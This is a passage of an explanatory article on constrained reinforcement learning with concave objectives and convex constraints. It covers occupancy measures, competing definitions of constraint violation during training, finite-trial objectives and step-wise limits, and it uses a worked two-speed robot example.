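# Reinforcement learning with concave objectives and convex constraints: what can be guaranteed during training

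## What is the learning problem?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an unfamiliar environment. In the standard version, the agent tries to maximise its total numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on other quantities. For example, a delivery robot should be quick without burning out its motors, and a network operator should carry as much traffic as it can without leaving any customer with too little capacity. In a fairly general version of the problem, the goal may be any concave function of the agent's expected behaviour, and the limits may apply to any convex functions of it. A function is concave if its value at an average of two points is never below the average of its values at those points, and convex if it is never above that average. Concave functions are the usual way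 to model diminishing returns. Linear functions are both concave and convex, so the problem of adding up rewards and costs is a special case.

### Policies, rewards and costs

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (such as a robot's position and battery level) and a set of actions. At each step the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In the episodic version, each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, H, after which the environment returns to the starting state and the next episode begins.

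A policy gives the probability of each action in each state (and, in episodes, at each step). The learner commits to one policy at the start of an episode, observes what happens, and may choose a different policy for the next episode.

A constrained MDP gives each state-action pair a reward r(s, a) and a list of costs c(s, a), with one entry for each quantity that needs a limit, such as fuel, wear or collisions. In the simplest version, the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping the expected total of each cost within its limit. These expectations are averages over the chance events in the environment and the policy's own random choices. The agent knows the states, the actions, the episode length and the limits, but has to estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from experience.

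That last point is why limits during training are a subject of their own. Checking the final policy would be enough if all training took place in a simulator, but some of it takes place in the real world. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) gives power grids, autonomous vehicles and robot hardware as cases where a failure during learning can damage equipment or hurt people. Researchers call the problem of avoiding such failures safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among the open problems of AI safety, and newer work such as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) still cites that paper alongside the standard textbook on constrained MDPs.

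How strict the limits must be depends on the application. Brantley and colleagues acknowledge that a method which gathers all its own data will sometimes break the limits in order to learn where they are. They consider this tolerable when an advertiser overspends a monthly budget, but not when the system recommends drugs for severe diseases or drives a car. In those riskier cases, they suggest, the algorithm may need data collected in advance, even if that data is expensive. Agarwal's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Reinforcement Learning for Concave Objectives and Convex Constraints*, starts from the stricter premise that many applications in robotics and autonomous driving allow no violations, even during training.

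### The problem with curved goals and limits

The general form replaces the two sums with functions of them. Write R for a policy's expected total reward over an episode and C for the list of its expected total costs. The learner's target is then the policy that solves

maximise f(R) subject to g(C) ≤ 0,

where f is concave and g is convex. Separate ceilings on several costs fit this form: let g be the largest amount by which any cost exceeds its own ceiling, which is a convex function. A curved g can also express limits that no list of ceilings captures, for instance that the costs taken together stay within a certain distance of a reference point.

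A robot with two speeds shows the whole structure at a size that one can solve by hand. At each step it moves either "fast", which earns reward 1 and incurs cost 1, or "slow", which earns and costs nothing. There is only one state. Let x be the expected share of fast steps, so that x is both the average reward and the average cost per step, and let

f(x) = 2x − x² and g(x) = x² − 1/4.

Speed has diminishing returns. Going from never fast to fast half the time raises f from 0 to 3/4, and going from there to always fast adds only 1/4. But f still increases over the whole interval, so without a limit the robot would choose x = 1. The limit requires x ≤ 1/2, so the best allowed choice is x = 1/2, with f = 3/4.

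Two assumptions recur in the theory, and the robot problem satisfies both. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the change in its input, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|. The slopes of f and g are 2 − 2x and 2x, which both stay between 0 and 2 on the interval. Therefore L = 2 for both functions, and an error of 0.01 in the estimate of x changes either value by at most 0.02. The Slater condition requires some policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin, g ≤ −δ for a positive δ. Always moving slowly gives g(0) = −1/4, so δ is 1/4 for the robot. Brantley and colleagues need only the Lipschitz assumption for f and g. Agarwal also assumes slack in the constraints to design an algorithm that does not violate them.

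The functions are applied to expectations, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even when individual episodes violate it. Suppose an episode has a single step and the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its speed. Its expected share of fast steps is 1/2, so the policy meets the limit exactly. But each episode is either entirely slow, with g = −1/4, or entirely fast, with g = 3/4, so averaging g over episodes gives 1/4, which is above zero. In longer episodes the actual share is usually close to 1/2, but it still exceeds the limit in many of them.

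### Planning when the environment is known

Searching directly over policies is awkward, because the effect of a choice at one step depends on the choices at all the earlier ones. The remedy is to describe a policy by what it does on average. Its occupancy measure is the expected share of time that it spends on each state-action pair. For episodes one keeps a slightly finer record, ρ(s, a, h), the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h; averaging ρ over the H steps gives the shares. In the version of the problem without episodes, later steps usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step, and the occupancy measure becomes

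d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × P(state s and action a at time t).

Using ρ makes a policy's expected totals linear in ρ. The expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a, h) × r(s, a) over all states, actions and steps, and each expected total cost is computed the same way from its own cost function.

Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The entries must be non-negative, and at the first step all the probability must sit on the starting state. After that, probability must balance: the chance of being in state s′ at step h + 1 has to equal the chance of arriving there, which is the sum of ρ(s, a, h) × p(s′ | s, a) over all s and a. These conditions are all linear equations and inequalities, so the tables that satisfy them form a polytope, the many-dimensional relative of a polygon, with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Every point in it belongs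 to a policy, too. One recovers that policy by normalising:

π(a | s, h) = ρ(s, a, h) ÷ the sum of ρ(s, a′, h) over all actions a′.

Where the sum is zero the policy never reaches the state at that step, and any choice will do.

Planning in a known environment therefore means maximising f(R) over this polytope subject to g(C) ≤ 0. Since R and C are linear in ρ, the objective stays concave and the constraint stays convex, so the task is a convex program, in which every local optimum is a global one. Brantley and colleagues note that a computer can solve it in polynomial time under mild assumptions. If f and g are linear, the task is a linear program. In the course notes *Linear programming formulation*, which give the discounted version, a limit on cost appears as one extra inequality. With 10 states, 4 actions and 30 steps, the program has 1,200 unknowns, whereas a brute-force search over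 policies that pick one definite action for each state and step would have to check 4³⁰⁰ of them, a number with 181 digits. For the robot, the polytope is the line segment from x = 0 to x = 1.

The problem is convex in the occupancy measures but not in the policies. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* with a six-state example in which a policy midway between two others spreads the agent over the states less evenly than either. In a similar example, an agent makes two left-or-right choices. It ends on the left after two lefts, on the right after two rights, and in the middle after one of each. One policy goes left first with probability 1/3. After going left it always goes left again, and after going right it chooses either direction with equal probability. It ends in each place with probability 1/3, and so does its mirror image.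 Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state gives a policy that ends on the left with probability 3/8, in the middle with probability 1/4 and on the right with probability 3/8.

Tossing a coin once before the episode and following the chosen policy to the end does preserve the thirds, because it averages the occupancy measures themselves. Papers in this area call the result a mixture, or mixed policy. Normalising the mixture's occupancy measure gives a single policy with the same measure. More generally, Hazan and colleagues cite a classical result that, in the discounted case, a memoryless policy can achieve any occupancy measure that a policy with memory can.

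### Goals that depend on the whole occupancy measure

Once behaviour is a point d in a polytope, f and g need not look only at total reward and total cost. The wider form of the problem is

maximise f(d) subject to g(d) ≤ 0,

with f concave and g convex in the whole occupancy measure. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study it under the name "convex MDP". They minimise a convex function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed, and they list a dozen or so known problems that fit.

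One example is exploration without reward. An engineer who does not yet know what tasks a robot will face may want it to visit all the states as evenly as possible. The entropy of the occupancy measure, −Σ d log d, is concave and is highest when the visits are even. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, maximise this entropy while keeping the agent's expected cost under a ceiling or its behaviour close to that of a reference policy. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two occupancy measures, a convex measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Imitating an expert can also be the goal itself, in which case f penalises the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's.

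A third use is fairness. Agarwal's example is a wireless provider that wants to treat its users fairly while guaranteeing a minimum of service to certain premium customers. Each user has a separate reward, and f combines them. A common choice for f is the sum of the logarithms of the users' expected service. Doubling a badly served user's service then raises f as much as doubling a well-served user's, so the provider gains most per unit of capacity by improving service for the worst-served users. The guarantee to premium customers is a constraint.

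The slopes of entropy and the logarithm grow without bound as a share approaches zero, so neither function is Lipschitz over its whole domain. Hazan and colleagues avoid a related difficulty by adding a small constant inside the logarithm, so they optimise a smoothed entropy instead of the true one.

In general, a fixed reward cannot replace the objective f. For any fixed reward on state-action pairs, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it never randomises. Zahavy and colleagues point out that for some choices of f, such as entropy, no deterministic policy is optimal, so no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the convex problem. A reward that changes during learning can work, and many algorithms in the field rely on one.

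### Why solving state by state fails

A constraint or a curved objective can make the optimal policy random. A linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at a corner, and the corners of the polytope of occupancy measures correspond to deterministic policies. A constraint cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along the old edges, where the policy has to mix two actions. A curved objective can have its maximum away from any corner.

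For the robot with one-step episodes, the only deterministic policies are x = 0, which has no value, and x = 1, which breaks the limit. Reaching the optimum at x = 1/2 requires choosing the speed at random. Longer episodes reduce this need somewhat, because the robot can choose its speed based on the time step instead. With an even number of steps, it can reach the optimum by going fast for the first half and slow for the rest. With three steps, the best deterministic policy within the limit goes fast once, giving f = 5/9 compared with the optimal 3/4.

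When rewards and costs are additive, an optimal policy needs only a little randomness. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that if some policy satisfies all M constraints, there is an optimal randomised policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one would. This bound does not hold in general for concave objectives. In a one-state environment with 100 actions and no constraints, maximising entropy over the actions requires using all 100.

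A greater difficulty for algorithm designers is that constraints break Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most of reinforcement learning relies. In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy is optimal from every state, so an algorithm can work backwards from the end of the episode and choose the best action in each state separately. This no longer holds with constraints. Suppose an agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and then chooses once between fast and slow. Fast costs 1 in both states, but it earns 1/2 in A and 1 in B. Slow earns nothing and costs nothing. The expected cost may not exceed 1/2.

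The best plan is to use the whole allowance in B by always going fast there and always going slow in A. If each state were treated as the start, with the same limit, this plan would be too cautious in A, where the agent could go fast half the time, and would exceed the limit in B. The right action in A depends on how likely B is and on what the agent would do there, neither of which can be determined from A alone.

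*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that a constrained problem can have a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle. The optimal policy of a constrained MDP is certain to be optimal only from the initial state, so Brantley and colleagues could not use a standard device for controlling estimation errors in unconstrained problems. As a result, their bound is weaker by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states. A goal like entropy creates a further obstacle, even without constraints. Methods built on the Bellman equation need a sum of rewards over steps, and, as Wolf and colleagues observe, entropy is not such a sum.

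### Origins of the setting

The classical theory assumes that the controller already knows the environment's probabilities, so it involves no learning. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), characterises the occupancy measures that policies can achieve and uses them to turn the control problem into a linear program. In the typical case described by its publisher, Routledge, a single controller has several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others.

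Concave objectives and convex constraints have been studied together in bandit problems, which involve learning but no states. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the outcome of the option it picked. In *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, Agrawal and Devanur (2014) let each outcome be a list of numbers. The learner tries to maximise a concave, Lipschitz function of the average of these lists while keeping that average in a given convex set. This generalised earlier work on bandits with fixed resource budgets, and the intended applications included network routing, crowdsourcing and pay-per-click advertising. Agrawal and Devanur compare the learner with the best fixed distribution over the options, which is at least as good in expectation as any adaptive strategy. The two-speed robot is a bandit problem of this kind.

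Three groups soon returned to problems with states, each with a different approach. Hazan and colleagues studied a concave objective without constraints. Their method computes how the current mixture of policies distributes its visits, uses the slope of f at that distribution as a temporary reward, finds a policy that does well on that reward, and adds it to the mixture with a small weight. When f is entropy, the temporary reward is high in rarely visited states, which steers each new policy toward them.

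Cheung (2019), in *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes*, studied how to maximize a concave function of average outcomes in an unknown environment, in one long run without resets. Suppose an agent wants equal shares of several goods, each available in a different room, and the corridors between the rooms yield nothing. A policy whose action probabilities never change either gets stuck in one room or keeps leaving at a constant rate and wastes a fixed fraction of its time in the corridors. Cheung proves that every such policy can fall short by an amount that does not shrink with time. His algorithm switches between policies and deliberately delays the switches to limit the time lost to travel, but not for so long that the shares drift out of balance. This problem does not arise in episodic learning, because resetting to the starting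 state takes no time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) look for a policy whose expected measurements lie in a convex target set. The measurements may include costs, distances and visits to particular places. Their algorithm reduces this problem to a series of ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. In each round, it sets the reward at each step to minus a weighted sum of the measurements, and any standard algorithm can then look for a policy that does well on that reward. The learner runs this policy to estimate its expected measurements, then adjusts the weights to penalise whatever moves the results away from the target set. The output is a mixture of all the policies found. If the target set is attainable, the mixture's distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, apart from the errors of the subroutines.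 The method only looks for a policy that meets the constraints, but one can also maximise reward by adding "reward of at least b" to the constraints and searching for the highest attainable b.

Brantley and colleagues, three of whom coauthored that work, then combined a concave objective with convex constraints in the episodic setting. They drew directly on Agrawal and Devanur's techniques.

The two-speed robot illustrates the reduction of Miryoosefi and colleagues. Suppose the target is exactly x = 1/2. The standard algorithm returns "always slow" when the weight on fast steps is positive, because the temporary reward then favours slow steps, and "always fast" when the weight is negative. Over many rounds the two policies appear about equally often, so their mixture has an expected share of fast steps close to 1/2 and a value of g close to zero. But each always-fast policy on its own has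 g(1) = 3/4, and the robot had to run those policies to build the mixture.

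## What counts as respecting a constraint during training?

A mixture of always-slow and always-fast policies can meet the robot's limit even though half of the policies in the mixture break it badly. Whether the training run respected the constraint therefore depends on what one averages and when. Papers use several measures of violation, sometimes under the same name, and an algorithm can have zero violation under one measure while its violation under another grows with every episode.

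### Averaging before or after applying the limit

Suppose the learner runs policies π₁, …, π_K over K episodes, and let R_k and C_k stand for the expected total reward and the expected total costs of policy π_k. Brantley and colleagues average the costs first and apply the constraint function afterwards. Their measure, the averaged violation, is

g((C₁ + … + C_K) / K).

Their regret treats the objective the same way. If R* is the expected reward of the best policy that satisfies the constraints, the averaged regret is f(R*) − f((R₁ + … + R_K) / K).

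One can instead apply g to each episode and then average the results. This gives the signed average, in which an episode with room to spare still offsets one that goes over. Replacing each negative value with zero removes the offset. With [z]₊ for the larger of z and 0, the cancellation-free violation is the sum of [g(C_k)]₊ over all episodes, and dividing it by K makes it comparable with the other measures. The strictest standard is every-policy safety, which requires

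P(g(C_k) ≤ 0 for every k from 1 to K) ≥ 1 − ε

for some small ε that the designer chooses. The probability is there because the learner picks its policies from random data, and the data can mislead it.

For a convex g these measures come in a fixed order:

g(average of C_k) ≤ average of g(C_k) ≤ average of [g(C_k)]₊ ≤ largest [g(C_k)]₊.

The first step is Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function's value at an average is never above the average of its values. The second step holds because replacing negative numbers with zero cannot lower an average, and the third because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Every-policy safety means that the last quantity is zero with high probability. If g is linear, the first two quantities are equal, so the averaged measure is more lenient for curved constraints than for the linear ones that most of the literature studies.

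Suppose the two-speed robot goes slow throughout one episode and fast throughout the next, so that x alternates between 0 and 1. Since g(0) = −1/4 and g(1) = 3/4, an even number of episodes gives the following values.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the alternating robot |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged violation | g(average of x_k) | 0 |
| Signed average | average of g(x_k) | 0.25 |
| Cancellation-free violation per episode | average of [g(x_k)]₊ | 0.375 |
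| Largest excess in one episode | largest [g(x_k)]₊ | 0.75 |

The averaged regret is also zero, because f(1/2) = 0.75 is the best value within the limit. But a slow episode has utility f(0) = 0 and a fast one has f(1) = 1, so the mean utility per episode is 0.5, when 0.75 was attainable. A robot that went fast on half of its steps in every episode would have obtained more utility and stayed within the limit, in expectation, in each episode.

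The first and third rows of the table differ for two reasons. Curvature accounts for the rise from 0 to 0.25, and the rest arises because slow episodes no longer offset fast ones. Writing the limit as x − 1/2 ≤ 0 allows the same policies but removes the effect of curvature, so the signed average falls to zero and the mean excess to 0.25. For the robot's own g, the contribution of curvature equals the variance of x across episodes, so it shrinks quickly as the policies become more alike. If x alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, the signed average is 0.01 and the mean excess is 0.055. Once a learner has nearly settled, most of the violation that the averaged measure misses comes from slow episodes offsetting fast ones.

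Brantley and colleagues stress that their guarantees are "anytime", meaning that they hold after each episode. This protects a user who interrupts training, but it still allows the robot to alternate between slow and fast episodes. If the robot starts with a slow episode, its running average of x never rises above 1/2, so the averaged violation is never positive even though every second episode breaks the limit.

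The averaged measure is exactly the violation of the equal mixture of all K policies, so a bound on it also bounds the violation of the mixture that training produces. It is also the right measure during training for limits on quantities that accumulate across episodes. For example, an advertiser with a monthly budget can offset overspending on Monday by underspending on Tuesday. Brantley and colleagues also treat a stricter version of this case, in which the learner's actual consumption over the whole run, not just its expected consumption, must stay within a fixed budget with high probability. But if the harm arises within each episode and grows faster than the load, as when a motor overheats, averaging the load before calculating the harm gives the wrong answer.

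### Regret with and without cancellation

In this literature, the distinction between measures of violation that allow offsets and those that don't goes back to *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020), which studied additive rewards and costs, without curvature. It defined two quantities for each limit. One sums the signed differences between expected cost and the limit, and the other sums only the positive differences. A bound on the second also bounds the first, but the reverse isn't true, because negative differences can offset positive ones in the signed sum, which the paper called "error cancellations".

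They drew the same distinction for the objective. It matters there because the benchmark is the best policy that satisfies the constraints, and a policy that violates them can earn more. The alternating robot falls short of the benchmark by 0.75 in a slow episode and beats it by 0.25 in a fast one. Its mean regret per episode is 0.375 without cancellation and 0.25 with it, because signed regret subtracts what the robot gains by violating the constraints.

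Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. They bounded the cancellation-free quantities for the two that solve a linear program in each episode. For the other two, which penalise violation and adjust the penalty over time, they could bound only the signed sums, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the difficulty to oscillation, which keeps the individual policies of such methods from satisfying the constraints even approximately.

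Later papers use different names for the two notions. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call them weak and strong regret, and note that an algorithm can have zero weak regret while being unsafe in every other episode. For a vehicle learning to stay on a track, for example, driving too cautiously in the next episode does not make up for hitting a wall in this one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, use the terms soft and hard violation. They regard the soft version as standard for budgets and long-run averages, and repeat an earlier finding that hard violation can grow linearly with the number of episodes even when soft violation is zero.

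With several limits, offsetting can also happen between limits. Suppose a robot has one limit on heat and another on fuel. In odd episodes it exceeds the heat limit by 1 and stays below the fuel limit by 1, and in even episodes it does the opposite. The signed sum for each limit is zero, although the robot breaks one of them in every episode. Efroni and colleagues add up the excesses for each limit separately and report the largest total, which here is K/2. If g is instead the largest excess within each episode, the total is K. The two totals can differ by at most a factor equal to the number of limits, so the choice matters little with two limits and more with fifty.

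Theorists usually aim for a cancellation-free violation that grows more slowly than K, so that the average per episode tends to zero. Suppose the total excess after K episodes is at most 10√K. Over a million episodes, the total is at most 10,000, so at most 20% of episodes can exceed the limit by more than 0.05. Over a hundred million episodes, that share falls to 2%. As Müller and colleagues say, such a bound keeps the violation low in most episodes. It does not identify which episodes have a low violation, and it allows a small violation in every episode. Zhou and colleagues state that guarantees of this kind, soft or hard, do not imply safety in each episode.

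Guarantees also differ in which policy's violations they sum. In most algorithms for small environments, the policy in the analysis is the one that the agent actually runs. The method of Zhou and colleagues adds random exploratory actions to learn a compact description of a large environment. They therefore separate the return policy, which the algorithm outputs in each round, from the execution policy, which includes the exploration. Soft violation grows at best like √K for the return policy and K^(3/4) for the execution policy. For hard violation, the corresponding rates are √K and K^(7/8). At K = 10,000, ignoring constants, √K is 100, K^(3/4) is 1,000 and K^(7/8) is about 3,200.

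The best rates for the return policy also require exploration that never tapers off. Exploration then adds a term proportional to K to the execution policy's bound, so the bound no longer shows that the average violation declines. This matters because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a robot can collide with something while it explores even if the policy it finally returns is safe.

### When "zero violation" permits violations

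Some papers claim zero violation without guaranteeing that every policy used during training is safe. In *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021) explain in a footnote that an agent may still violate constraints early in learning, and that "zero" means O(1/T), where T is the number of steps. The average violation is at most some constant divided by T, so the total stays below a fixed amount however long the run lasts.

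This is much stronger than a bound proportional to 1/√T, which allows the total to keep growing. But the fixed amount may all occur at the start. Suppose the robot goes fast for its first 100 steps and then alternates between slow and fast. After T steps its average is x = 1/2 + 50/T, and g(x) = 50/T + 2,500/T². At T = 10,000 the violation is about 0.005, but during the first 100 steps the running average was 1 and the violation was 0.75. If those early steps damage the robot so that it cannot continue, the run never reaches T = 10,000 and the lower figure does not apply.

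Unlike the earlier measures, the one Agarwal and colleagues use covers one uninterrupted run instead of separate episodes and applies g to the average of the costs that the agent actually incurs. Their guarantee therefore applies to the realised run, not only to expected costs. They criticise averages over episodes because the constraint values may swing around the limit without the policies ever settling on a good one, but they consider the average over time natural for an endless run. This is reasonable when the limit itself concerns a long-run average, such as mean power consumption, although an hour below the limit can still offset an hour above it.

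A zero in a table of results can therefore mean several things. Zhou and colleagues compare published bounds in two tables, one for soft violation and one for hard violation, and both contain zeros. According to the hard-violation table, every method with a zero there starts with a known set of safe actions.

### What an expected value says about one run

Even every-policy safety constrains only expected values, so it allows the policy in which the robot chooses its speed by tossing a coin. If the robot tosses the coin only once, before the first of 100 steps, the result sets its speed for the whole episode, so making episodes longer does not help. A learner that ran this policy in every episode would satisfy every-policy safety, yet about half of its episodes would be fast throughout.

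If the robot instead tosses a new coin at every step, its expected share is the same and its actual share still exceeds 1/2 in about 46% of episodes, but the standard deviation of the share is only 0.05, so the excess is usually small. If it alternates strictly between slow and fast, the share is exactly 1/2 in every episode. The functions f and g have the same values for all three policies, because all three have the same expected reward and cost. The single coin toss is a realistic case, since the mixtures of Miryoosefi and colleagues work this way.

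*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) develops a theory of this gap, mainly for objectives. The agent runs a policy for n episodes, or trials, and d_n is the share of time it actually spends in each state. The usual formulation maximises f(E[d_n]), which corresponds to infinitely many trials. The paper proposes maximising E[f(d_n)], the expected value of f over the n trials the agent will really have. The two are equal if f is linear. If f is concave, E[f(d_n)] is no larger than f(E[d_n]) by Jensen's inequality, so the usual formulation can overestimate the value the agent will get. For the robot with one coin toss per episode, E[f(d_n)] = 0.75 − 1/(4n), which is 0.5 for a single episode and 0.725 for ten.

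The difference matters most when a policy gets only one chance. Mutti and colleagues mention a trading strategy that an investor can deploy in the market once, and a robot that trains in a simulator and then has to perform in a single real episode. They prove that optimising for infinitely many trials costs, with probability at least 1 − ε, no more than

4LH √(2S log(4H/ε) / n),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, H the episode length and S the number of states. The loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. As a numerical guarantee, however, the bound is weak for small n. With L = 1, three states, six steps and 95% confidence, it comes to about 146 for a single trial, although a function with L = 1 cannot vary by more than 2 over all possible distributions. It falls below 2 only after some 5,300 trials.

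Experiments by Mutti and colleagues are better evidence that the loss is real. They built three tiny environments, computed the best policy for one trial and the best policy for infinitely many, and ran each 1,000 times. In the first environment, the agent had six steps in which to visit three states as evenly as possible. The single-trial policy visited them evenly every time, while the infinite-trial policy randomised in all three states and sometimes visited them unevenly. In an imitation task with twelve steps, the single-trial policy always matched the expert's distribution and the infinite-trial policy sometimes did not. The single-trial policy also did better in a third task, a choice between safe and risky investments. The environments were chosen for simplicity, so the results show that the gap can be large but not how large it is in typical applications.

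The better policies in these experiments keep track of what has happened in the episode. A small variant of the robot problem shows why this helps. Suppose an episode has two steps, a command to go fast works only half of the time, and the actual share of fast steps must never exceed 1/2. A robot with memory can command "fast" at the first step and try again only if the command failed. It reaches a share of 1/2 with probability 3/4, for an expected utility of 0.5625. A robot without memory can safely give the command at only one of the two steps, so its expected utility is 0.375. Memory gives no such advantage with expected totals, because memoryless policies can reach every attainable occupancy measure.

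Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023) treat the general case in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*. For a single trial, some optimal policy always depends on the history and never randomises. The best memoryless policy may have to randomise, and they prove that this randomness lowers its performance. The same holds for a few trials in sequence, or for several agents that act in parallel and can communicate. Parallel agents that can't communicate may need to randomise as well as remember, presumably because identical agents with identical histories would otherwise all do the same thing.

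This makes planning much harder. The single-trial problem can be turned into an ordinary MDP by treating each possible history as a state and giving the whole reward, f of the visits so far, at the end of the episode. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. An environment with 10 states and 30 steps has more than 10³⁰ of them, whereas the linear program for expected totals, with 4 actions, had 1,200 unknowns. Mutti and colleagues prove that the problem itself is NP-hard in general, even when the environment is known, so almost certainly no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The amount of data needed is a lesser obstacle, since they show that regret proportional to √K over K episodes is still possible if computation is ignored.

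Practical methods therefore use approximations. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, extend the theory to infinite runs in which later steps count for less. They show that in some problems a policy that varies with time beats every fixed one, and a policy that uses its history beats every policy that uses only the time and the current state. Their planner records the discounted visits so far instead of the complete history, and uses tree search, which simulates possible continuations before choosing each action. Searching only H steps ahead adds an error of at most 8L times γ to the power H. For L = 1 and γ = 0.9, this error is below 0.01 with a horizon of 64 steps. The planner outperformed the baselines in their tests.

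Both papers by Mutti and colleagues list reinforcement learning with linear constraints among the problems where finite and infinite trials are equivalent. That is correct for constraints on expected cost, because the expectation of a linear function does not depend on the number of trials. But the equivalence does not cover how often a run exceeds the limit. For example, the robot with the single coin toss also breaks the linear limit x ≤ 1/2 in half of its episodes.

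Requiring E[g] ≤ 0 over actual runs would exclude that robot, whose E[g] is 1/4. It would still admit a robot that goes fast throughout a quarter of its episodes and slow throughout the rest, since 1/4 × 3/4 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 0. Possible slow runs then offset possible fast runs of the same policy. A designer who cares how often runs break the limit has to constrain the probability of a violation directly.

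### Limits on every step

A different approach is to impose the limit on each decision. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, set a threshold τ for the mean cost of every action that the agent takes. Their measure of violation is the sum, over all episodes k and steps h, of

[c_h(s, a) − τ]₊,

where s and a are the state and action that actually occur. A cheap step cannot pay for an expensive one, within an episode or across episodes.

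A step-wise limit changes which policies are allowed as well as how violations are counted. If the robot's threshold is 1/2, going fast is never allowed because it has a cost of 1. The only safe policy is then to always go slow, which gives a utility of 0 instead of 0.75. A step-wise limit suits harms that a single decision can cause, but it can forbid reasonable behaviour when the constraint is on wear, fuel or bandwidth.

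In return, planning becomes simple again, because states no longer share a cost allowance and the problem can be solved state by state. An action is safe if its mean cost is at most τ and every state it might lead to still has a safe action. We can find the safe actions by working backwards from the last step. Removing the unsafe actions leaves an ordinary MDP, whose optimal policy needs no randomness and is optimal from every state it can reach.

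An action is unsafe under this definition if it has even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a state with no safe continuation. The definition is less strict about costs, which are random, and requires only that the mean cost of each step stay below τ. With τ = 1/2, an action that costs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise counts as safe, although it exceeds the threshold in two out of five uses on average.

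Zuo and colleagues' learner does not know in advance which actions are safe. It requires only that some safe policy exist from the starting state, and it keeps every action its data have not ruled out, so it will take unsafe actions while it learns. With high probability, its total violation over K episodes grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors. If the costs of unsafe actions exceed the threshold τ by a fixed margin, the violation grows no faster than a power of log K. The margin matters because it takes on the order of 10,000 observations to distinguish a mean cost of 0.51 from a threshold of 0.50, but only a handful to distinguish 0.9. Their regret, unlike their violation, is a signed sum, so extra reward from an unsafe episode can still offset low reward in another.

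Step-wise limits can also make parts of the learning problem easier. If the safe actions avoid the random branches of an environment, the rewards of safe policies vary less and the learner needs less data to compare them. The regret bound has one term for the variance of rewards under safe policies and another for the difficulty of ruling out unsafe actions, and Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid either dependence. When the total reward of safe policies has no variance, the regret bound becomes polylogarithmic in K for a fixed environment.

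## What does an optimistic learner guarantee?

Zuo and colleagues' learner keeps every action that its data have not ruled out. Brantley and colleagues' algorithm, ConRL, applies a similar idea to whole policies. Before each episode, it picks the policy that would be best if every uncertain reward and cost had the most favourable value consistent with the data. This approach, called optimism under uncertainty, is a standard way to explore in ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy chosen this way either performs about as well as estimated or produces data that correct the estimate.

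### Planning with a bonus

Suppose first that rewards and costs simply add up, and that each of M costs has its own ceiling. At the start of episode k, ConRL counts N(s, a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s so far (or 1 if it never has). From the same records it computes the average reward r̂(s, a), the average costs ĉ(s, a), and the share p̂(s′ | s, a) of those visits after which the agent moved to state s′. Then it computes a bonus,

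b(s, a) = min{2H, H √(2 ln(8SAH(M + 1)k² / ε) / N(s, a))},

where H is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the probability of failure that the designer accepts.

ConRL adds the bonus to each estimated reward, subtracts it from each estimated cost and leaves p̂ unchanged. It then solves the linear program for occupancy measures using these values, and the agent runs the resulting policy for one episode. The bonus includes the factor H because a mistake about where an action leads can change the total reward or cost for the rest of the episode by up to about H. A single bonus therefore covers errors in the rewards, the costs and the transition probabilities.

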